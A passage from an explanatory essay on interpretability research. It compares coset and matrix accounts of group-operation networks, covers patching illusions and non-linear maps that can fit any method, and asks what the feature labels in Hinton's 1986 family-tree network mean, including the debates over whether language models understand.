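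They illustrate the idea with a unit that receives one number from each shuffle:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input if the first shuffle moves the card in place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input if the second shuffle moves the card in this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to place 2, and the second moves the card in place 2 to place 1, the inputs are −2 and 2. They cancel exactly when the places match, which is when the two shuffles together take the card from place 5 to place 1. So if the unit is active, the combined shuffle doesn't take the card from place 5 to place 1. The unit is a ReLU, so it is also off when the total is negative, but a partner unit with opposite signs is active in those cases. There are 25 pairs of starting and finishing places, and knowing which of them a shuffle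 contains is enough to identify it.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks and removed every unit that did not follow the cosets of some subgroup. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of them and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

So ablations supported each account but could not distinguish between them, because a signal that is constant on cosets is built from only a few of the irreducible representations. Removing the directions for the matrices therefore removes the coset signal too.

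Stander and colleagues had a better argument from outgoing weights. The average correlation between these weights was 81.4% for units that followed the same coset, but −0.2% for units that followed cosets of different but closely related subgroups, even though those units often used the same kind of matrix. Later layers therefore seemed to distinguish between cosets rather than between matrices.

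### The test that separated the accounts

Stander and colleagues also made more specific changes to their networks and correctly predicted the result of each. For example, the coset account requires the inputs from the two shuffles to cancel, so reversing the sign of one should ruin the network's performance, while reversing both should do no harm.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on networks that could not use cosets. The networks added numbers on a clock with 53 hours. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups that could divide it into useful cosets.

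| Change to the network | Accuracy, shuffles of five cards | Accuracy, 53-hour clock |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the codes for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

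Every change affected both kinds of network in the same direction. Stander and colleagues had found that replacing each ReLU with an absolute value lowered the error in their networks, and had cited this as something the matrix account did not predict. But the same replacement also lowered the error in the clock networks. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their failure to do so was only weak evidence for it.

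Wu and colleagues used a stricter test, which turns an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of the network's accuracy. Anyone can find the exact accuracy by trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. An explanation that captures how the network works should provide a shortcut:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
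3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the winning margin is larger than that limit. The real network must get all of these right.

If the right answer wins by 10 points in the idealised network, for instance, and the difference between the two networks can reduce that lead by at most 8, the real network also gives the right answer. A vague explanation leaves the idealised network too far from the real one, and the guaranteed accuracy falls to 0%.

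For the coset account, the guarantee was 0% in all 100 networks tested. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, because it did not specify how ReLUs multiply matrices.

Wu and colleagues' own account combines the two. The 4 × 4 matrices act on a four-dimensional space that contains five evenly spaced points, as the corners of a tetrahedron are four evenly spaced points in three dimensions. Shuffling five cards corresponds to shuffling these five points. The network has a unit, or a group of units, for each pair of points b and b′, and its score for a possible answer z to the shuffles x and y is

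−Σ (b · Mb′) × ReLU(a · (b − b′)),

where a is a fixed direction, M is the matrix for x⁻¹zy⁻¹ and the sum runs over all pairs. If z is right, M leaves every point where it is. Two different points, scaled to length 1, have a product of −¼, so every pair adds ¼ of its ReLU term to the score. If z is wrong, M moves some points onto others. A point's product with itself is 1, so those pairs subtract their whole ReLU term instead.

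This explains both earlier observations. The input to each unit is a combination of entries from one kind of matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues found. This input also takes only five values, one for each point, so it is constant on cosets.

Chughtai and colleagues could not explain why networks learned one kind of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another, but this account does. The more common kind needs five points and so at least 25 units, whereas the rarer kind needs ten points and so at least 100.

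| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| Combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks and close to zero for most of the rest. Many of the networks with low guarantees visibly differed from the account, for example by lacking units for some pairs of points. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks.

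A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account, because a cleverer way of turning it into a proof might give a higher guarantee. All the networks had the properties that the two earlier groups described. But those groups described individual units, and neither fully explained how the units together produce the answer.

### Patches that open a dormant path

A patch can produce exactly the predicted answer and still identify the wrong direction. Makelov and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that simply copies a number x. Its three hidden units have activities x, 0 and x, and its output is

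y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

Only h₃ carries the number to the output. The unit h₁ also holds the number but is *disconnected*, because its outgoing weight is 0. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is *dormant*, because its activity is always 0.

Patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, changes the activities from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as when patching h₃. The inputs differ along this direction because of h₁, but the patch also changes h₂, and only that change affects the output. An experimenter who saw only the output would conclude that this direction normally carries the number.

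Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives something to somebody, which it should continue with "Mary". They then patched in activity from a sentence with the names in the opposite order, to try to make the model output "John". Earlier work had found that one layer contributes almost nothing to this task, but a computer search still found a direction in that layer that seemed to carry the order of the names. They compared this direction with one in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

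| What they patched | Fall in the preference for "Mary" | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| A direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer gives "Mary" a higher score than the alternative. Removing the disconnected part took away most of the effect in the layer but little of it in the residual stream.

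Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this check can reject genuine directions. They applied it to h₃ in the copying network. When they removed the part that has no effect on the output, patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5.

The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, but that calculation leaves the shortened direction shorter than that. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5 again. But the halfway direction between h₁ and h₂ then also gives 5, because a network with a single output responds to only one direction in its hidden layer. The check therefore doesn't distinguish the genuine direction from the misleading one in this example. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles.

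Wu, Geiger and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch changed only 4.2% of the answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this job, so removing almost half of the preference through one of them is still important. The comparison with the whole layer supports their interpretation, because replacing everything in the layer, including the supposed carrier of name order, slightly strengthened the preference for "Mary". At the least, the effect of changing the direction alone does not reliably show what the layer normally contributes.

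The risk depends on the relative sizes of the layers. The GPT-2 layer has 3,072 units but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. In Hinton's network, the six person units feed 12 central units, so normally none of their directions is disconnected, and the nationality test should avoid this problem. A search for directions in the central layer might run into it, because those 12 units feed only six, which leaves at least six dimensions disconnected.

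### Thousands of explanations for four inputs

Even when every intervention works as predicted, other explanations may pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, chose a network small enough to check the possibilities one by one. It had two hidden layers of three units each and learned XOR, which outputs 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same.

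There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1, but not both. Another is to check for "1 then 0" and "0 then 1" separately and accept either.

Méloux and colleagues first looked for parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85, which had an average of 535.8 interpretations each as a series of logical steps, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They then started instead from two candidate methods and looked for places in the network where patching matched them perfectly. They found 159 matches, including some for each method.

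As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but it stopped falling at about four tasks.

These counts partly reflect how simple the task was. XOR has only four basic inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail. Many of the alternatives also describe the same method carried out by different units, and these differences matter less to someone who only wants to know the method. An explanation of the family-tree network has to fit all 104 questions. Still, a perfect score for one explanation does not rule out the alternatives unless somebody has tested them too.

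Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control a network. But their results show that current tests are not strict enough to identify the one method the network uses. Choosing the simplest explanation did not solve this problem in their experiments, because no single explanation was the simplest.

### Maps that can fit anything

The number of possible explanations grows further if the experimenter can define features in any way. Many studies start with a guess at the network's method, then train a *map* that translates the network's activities into the steps of that method. They change one step, translate the result back into activities and check whether the network gives the answer the method would give after the same change. The map is usually linear, so each step corresponds to one or more directions.

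Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, a perfect map exists between any network and any method for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
- No two inputs produce the same activities in any layer.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible answer.
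- The network has enough units and layers to fit the steps of the method in order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The theorem holds because an unrestricted map can behave like a lookup table. Each pattern of activity identifies its input, which determines the answer the method would give after the change. The table can therefore list, for each pattern, a replacement pattern that makes the network give that answer. This is possible even if no step inside the network resembles the method.

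The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of different complexity and tested them on new cases. They used the task with Mary and John on Pythia models, including some untrained ones. Their most flexible maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100% on the untrained models, which cannot do the task. On a small untrained network that had to compare two pairs of inputs, these maps reached over 80%.

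The largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A complex map fitted the model almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, but a linear map came close only once training was complete. Success with a linear map is therefore better evidence about the network, as long as the network represents the feature along a direction. If the network represents the feature in a more complicated way, a linear map will miss it, and they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

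The nationality test doesn't require a trained map. The experimenter chooses unit 1 by looking at its weights, takes the new value from a real question, and writes down the expected answers before applying the patch.

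## Whether a feature means what its label says

The usual argument for a label has two premises and a conclusion. For unit 2 of Hinton's family-tree network it runs:

1. The activity of unit 2 tracks generation.
2. The network uses that activity to answer correctly.
3. Therefore, unit 2 represents generation.

The published weights support the first premise for all 24 people. The second is likely, although the 1986 papers report no intervention that would confirm it. But even if both premises are true, they do not show that the feature means "generation", because both would also hold for the label "has grandchildren, has grandparents or has neither". In these trees, the people in the oldest generation are exactly those with grandchildren, and the people in the youngest are exactly those with grandparents. The labels still differ in meaning, since a childless great-uncle belongs to the oldest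 generation but has no grandchildren.

Current definitions do not settle whether a feature represents the concept in its label or another concept that coincides with it. According to *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a common practical criterion is that a neuron represents a concept if its activation can classify that concept. Barez and colleagues also expect that raising or suppressing a feature will change the behaviour associated with its concept. In Hinton's family trees, the labels "generation" and "has grandchildren" would pass or fail both tests together.

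### Describing a unit without naming it

Hinton suggested in 1986 that a unit can be described by listing the people for whom it is active. This avoids having to choose between the labels "generation" and "has grandchildren", because both pick out the same people. A good unit is then one that divides the people in a way that makes the regularities of the trees easy to express, and learning is a search through possible sets of divisions. But a list doesn't predict whether the unit would be active for a 25th person, while a label is partly a guess about that.

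Hinton's second caution, from 1989, is that a code is local or distributed only relative to a vocabulary, and that one can always invent a language in which the same network is local. The crossed unit in the four-person example is active for Ada and Dan but not for Ben and Cleo. English has no word for that pair, but if it did, the crossed unit would detect it as cleanly as the generation unit detects parents. A unit that nobody can label may therefore respond to a consistent category that has no name.

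In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned programmers against calling parts of their programs "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces his advice to call the main loop "G0034" instead, and to see whether anybody still believes that it carries out some part of understanding.

Hinton did not make quite the same mistake as McDermott's programmers, who named a part after what they hoped it would do. He chose his labels after seeing weights that fitted them far too well for chance. But the names on the input units deserve the same treatment. If Colin became P11, "has-father" became R3, and so on for all 24 people and 12 relationships, the network and its training would not change. Someone who had only the codes and the weights could still discover that unit 1 splits the P's into two sets, that no question about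 one set has an answer in the other, and that unit 2 sorts the P's into three levels. They would need the original names to learn that the sets are nationalities and the levels are generations.

They might even read the P's as rooms in two separate buildings and the R's as 12 kinds of sign that direct visitors from one room to another. If the signs link the rooms in the same pattern as the relationships link the people, the training examples are identical. Training from the same starting weights would then produce an identical network. Its owner would label unit 1 "building" and unit 2 "floor", and the weights would support those labels exactly as well as they supported Hinton's.

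### "English" and "generation" in a closed world

The labels fit easily because the family trees contain so little information. "English" means only that a person belongs to one of two unconnected trees, and no question concerns language, country or citizenship. "Generation" has no link to time, because the trees include no dates of birth. In real families, generation and age don't always match, as when an uncle is younger than his nephew.

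Hinton notes that in many tasks a feature such as "male" is useful for describing relationships and also goes with observable properties such as hairiness and size. He deliberately left those properties out of the network's inputs to make the problem harder, so the network learned only the feature's role in describing relationships.

Adding new people to the network would test how widely each label applies. An experimenter could add an input unit for a new person and train only that unit's outgoing weights on a few questions about that person, leaving every other weight fixed. The trained weights into units 1 and 2 would then show how those units represent the person.

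| Newcomer | Question or questions for training | If the unit marks a place in the trees | If it marks something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paolo, an Italian who marries Charlotte | Who is his wife? | Unit 1 treats him as English | Nationality: unit 1 treats him as Italian |
| Alice, aged 30, who marries Andrew | Who is her husband? | Unit 2 puts her in the oldest generation | Age: unit 2 puts her in the middle one |
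| Edward, Andrew's childless brother | Who are his brother, nephew and niece? | Unit 2 puts him in the oldest generation | Having grandchildren: unit 2 puts him in the middle one |

The first two results are easy to predict. Training would have no access to Paolo's birthplace or Alice's age, so it could not push their weights towards the broader reading. Edward's result is harder to predict because his nephew James belongs to the middle generation, whereas every nephew in the original questions belongs to the youngest. Giving Edward the value for the oldest generation would help to produce James if the later layers had learned that a nephew is one generation below his uncle, but not if they had learned only that nephews are young.

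For "nationality" to be correct, the unit would have to follow nationality where it differs from tree membership, and the network's answers would have to depend on the unit in those cases. A researcher could test this by adding inputs for birthplace, a few mixed marriages, and questions such as which language a person grew up speaking. If unit 1 then grouped Paolo with the Italians, and patching it changed the answer about his language, "nationality" would be a fair description. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes causal representation learning, a field that assumes true underlying factors generated the data. For Hinton's 104 questions, those factors are positions in two printed diagrams, not age or citizenship.

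The label "English" is narrow but correct as a name for the 12 people in the top row of the weight diagram. No existing input could refute it, because the network cannot receive a person outside the 24. By contrast, an orange jumper would show that the label "basketball" is wrong for a direction that actually registers orange. However, a reader who takes "English" in its ordinary sense may expect the unit to classify people outside the 24. "Belongs to the English tree" and "level in the tree" are longer but better labels because they avoid this kind of misreading.

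### What a representation has to do

Even a better label leaves open whether a feature represents what the label names. In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argues that something should be called a representation only if its being one helps explain how the system works, beyond its role as a link in a causal chain. His example is the firing pin in a gun. Pulling the trigger moves the pin, and the pin's movement makes the gun fire. So the pin tracks the trigger and the gun uses the pin, but calling the pin a representation of the trigger explains nothing further. Ramsey thinks that many so-called detectors are in the same position. His challenge applies directly to the argument for unit 2, because a firing pin satisfies both of that argument's premises.

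Maps meet Ramsey's standard better, because a map's layout mirrors the ground's and a traveller uses the map in place of the ground to work out a route. A network's codes could work this way if parents' codes always differed from their children's in the same way and the later layers used that difference to step up or down the tree. Paccanaro and Hinton's later system explicitly works this way, because each relationship in it is one fixed operation that moves a person's point to the answer's point. The 1986 network would take such steps mainly in its central layer. Neither paper shows that layer's weights, so the famous diagram leaves out the part that matters most on Ramsey's view.

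Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks for something easier to test. A pattern of activity represents a property of the inputs if it meets three criteria:

- *Information*: the activity carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

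Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory rather than a strict definition. They are also stronger than ordinary usage in machine learning, where people call any internal activity a "representation".

The third criterion is meant to explain failures. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from Google, wrongly marks "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to the model misclassifying "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something inside the model can represent a part of speech incorrectly. A device can malfunction without representing anything incorrectly, as when a gun goes off because somebody dropped it.

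In the finished network, unit 2 takes a suitable value for each of the 24 people, but an experimenter could test whether it can misrepresent someone by replacing Colin's weight into the unit with Andrew's. If the network then answered questions about Colin as though he were a grandfather, and restoring the weight corrected the answers, it would be natural to say that the unit had misrepresented Colin's generation. Harding's own test for the misrepresentation criterion also involves intervening to correct the activity.

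One of Hinton's two runs got a held-out question wrong. Unit 2 probably did not cause the error, because it has the same activity for a person in every question, and the network had learned to answer all its training questions about that person. The error more likely arose in the later layers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third criterion on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success or failure. As this example illustrates, a correct representation can precede a wrong answer if later processing goes wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the criterion redundant for its purposes.

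*Representation in large language models* also objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a task, so the same activity might represent a property in one task and not in another. This makes claims about representation less general, which is a drawback for a language model with many uses. But it is an advantage for a network that only ever answers 104 questions, because the claim itself then limits the label to that task.

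Error also needs a standard to measure it against, and information alone doesn't provide one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that in the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory a state can carry only true information, which rules out misrepresentation unless the theory adds something else, usually a function. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both carry information about temperature, but only the thermometer has the function of indicating it. The paper then asks whether the thermometer represents temperature in its own right or only for the person who reads it. The same question applies to unit 2, which Hinton interprets from the diagram and the central layer uses as input.

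The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives an account of representation that does not depend on a human reader. He holds that representations are internal states that stand in exploitable relations to the world and interact in processes that serve a task, and that learning is one way a system can acquire its task. Unit 2 would then represent whatever explains how it helps the network answer its training questions correctly. This favours "level in the tree" over "age", since levels, not ages, generated the right answers. It gives less reason to prefer "level in the tree" to "has grandchildren", because in these trees one can restate every rule about levels in terms of grandparents and grandchildren without changing any answer.

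### Contact with the world

Some philosophers think a code needs a connection to the things it is about. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish several kinds of connection, or "grounding". One kind connects a code to other codes, much as a dictionary explains words by other words. They argue that the most important kind is referential grounding, which ties a code to particular things in the world, and that causal history can provide it.

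Judged by its training alone, Hinton's network has only the dictionary kind of meaning. The relations between its codes fit the rooms and buildings as well as they fit the families, so they cannot determine which the codes are about. A network trained on the Kennedys, as Baek and colleagues' networks were, has codes with a causal link to real people, because real births led to records and the records led to its training examples. A network trained on an invented family of the same shape lacks that link, even if the two networks end up with identical weights.

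If reference depends on history in this way, neither inspecting the weights nor intervening on the network can fully settle what a feature is about. The difference matters for the larger claim that a network understands its words, but not for predicting its answers, because the two networks would behave identically.

### Two theories of meaning in one small network

Hinton makes that claim about language models, and he uses the family-tree network to support it. The idea begins in the 1986 paper, where he contrasts two theories of concepts. In the *componential* theory, a concept is a set of features. This explains why some concepts resemble each other, but it explains little about how people reason with them. In the *structuralist* theory, a concept gets its identity from its relationships to other concepts.

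In *Learning to predict the next word*, a lecture from their 2012 course, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky argue on a slide headed "Both sides are wrong" that a network can use feature vectors to implement a graph of relationships. The family-tree network starts with arbitrary symbols and facts that relate them. In WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton explains that the only property of a symbol is whether it is the same as another symbol or different. The same is true of one-hot codes. Training turns the relationships into features of each person, and the later layers turn the features back into relationships, including some that the network never received.

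This demonstrates that the two theories are compatible, since the person units have recognisable features and the network answers relational questions, including most of the held-out ones. The demonstration would work even if the labels were "building" and "floor", because it concerns how features and relationships fit together, not what they refer to.

In recent lectures Hinton goes much further. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2024, he said that he had introduced the small model as a theory of how people learn what words mean. He also said that language models turn words into features, let the features interact and use the results to predict the features of the next word. In his words, "that is understanding" (Buntz, 2024, *Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities*). The abstract of his June 2025 lecture calls large language models the descendants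 of the small one and by far the best model of how people understand language (University of Bristol, *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*). He made the same argument in a lecture in Hobart (Stellar Moments, *geoffrey hinton ai and our future*).

The Bristol abstract describes the family-tree network as small enough to show what features it learned and how they interacted. The 1986 papers do show the features. For the interactions, the conference paper gives a plausible rule, that an old person's husband is also old, but neither paper identifies units that carry out such rules.

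Transformers descend from Hinton's 1986 network, but they also differ from it greatly. Hinton's network gives Colin the same six person-unit activities in every question, whereas a transformer revises its vector for a word according to the words around it. Hinton's newer analogy for how words combine compares them to Lego bricks, as Perimeter Institute's *perimeter symposium ai sparks big questions and big ideas* recounts. Grindrod (2026) argues in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* that the way transformers work yields a new theory of how context and meaning are related. If that is right, some of what language models contribute to the theory of meaning was absent from the 1986 network, so that network cannot be evidence for it.

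The 1986 paper was more guarded about comparing networks with the brain. Hinton wrote that many aspects of back-propagation made it highly implausible as a model of learning in real neural networks, and that he was not claiming the brain works this way. He could consistently hold that people and networks learn similar features in different ways, but the features a network learned for 24 people in a closed world are weak evidence that they do.

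### The critics

Noam Chomsky is the opponent whom reports of these lectures name most often. Buntz summarises his view as the claim that human language depends on innate structures that AI systems lack. In a 2023 essay with Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, Chomsky argued more sharply that language models explain nothing about human language because they learn languages humans could never acquire as easily as languages humans can. Hinton replies that the symbolic approach never produced a system that worked. This is a fair point about engineering, but a system can work well without working as people do, so it does not answer the objection. Experiments answer it better. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small language models on artificially scrambled versions of English and found that the models learned these less well than real English.

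Hinton and his former protégé Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, disagree about how conscious language models are. When Hinton spoke in Toronto in June 2025, Frosst called them "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree", according to University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week*. Hinton places them quite close to humans. Whether unit 2 represents generation doesn't affect that dispute, since neither man suggests that representing something is enough for consciousness.

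The objection most relevant to Hinton's argument comes from Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, because meaning links the form to something outside language. The family-tree network is a small example. By the definition Hinton gave in Las Vegas, it understands "father" because it turns the word into features that interact to predict an answer. But if the same input were labelled "follow the red sign upstairs", the identical network would understand that just as well by this definition, and it could not understand the input both ways.

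Hinton's best reply is that size changes this. A language model's training text connects "father" to births, ages, schools and inheritance, and a reading in terms of rooms and signs would soon stop fitting. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer another reply, that some language models, particularly those that developers have trained further with human feedback, have the right causal history to refer to things. Both replies may save the conclusion, but they rely on features of language models that the 1986 network lacks, so that network doesn't count as evidence for them.

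In slides for a 2012 lecture, Hinton and colleagues also remark, while discussing speech recognition, that words can be predicted quite well without full understanding. They had much weaker predictors in mind, so this does not contradict Hinton's present view. But it does mean that some further argument is needed to count successful prediction as understanding, and in the lectures that argument is the claim about features.

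Researchers still disagree about what those features describe. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models do not directly represent the world, but represent a class of appropriate linguistic output that their makers have constructed. Williams and colleagues ask whether such models represent causal facts about real things or only the grammar and distribution of words. The family trees cannot help answer this, because a complete list of the correct sentences is also a complete description of the families. An experiment would need a world in which some facts never appear in the training sentences, and a way to check whether the network's features match the facts or the sentences.
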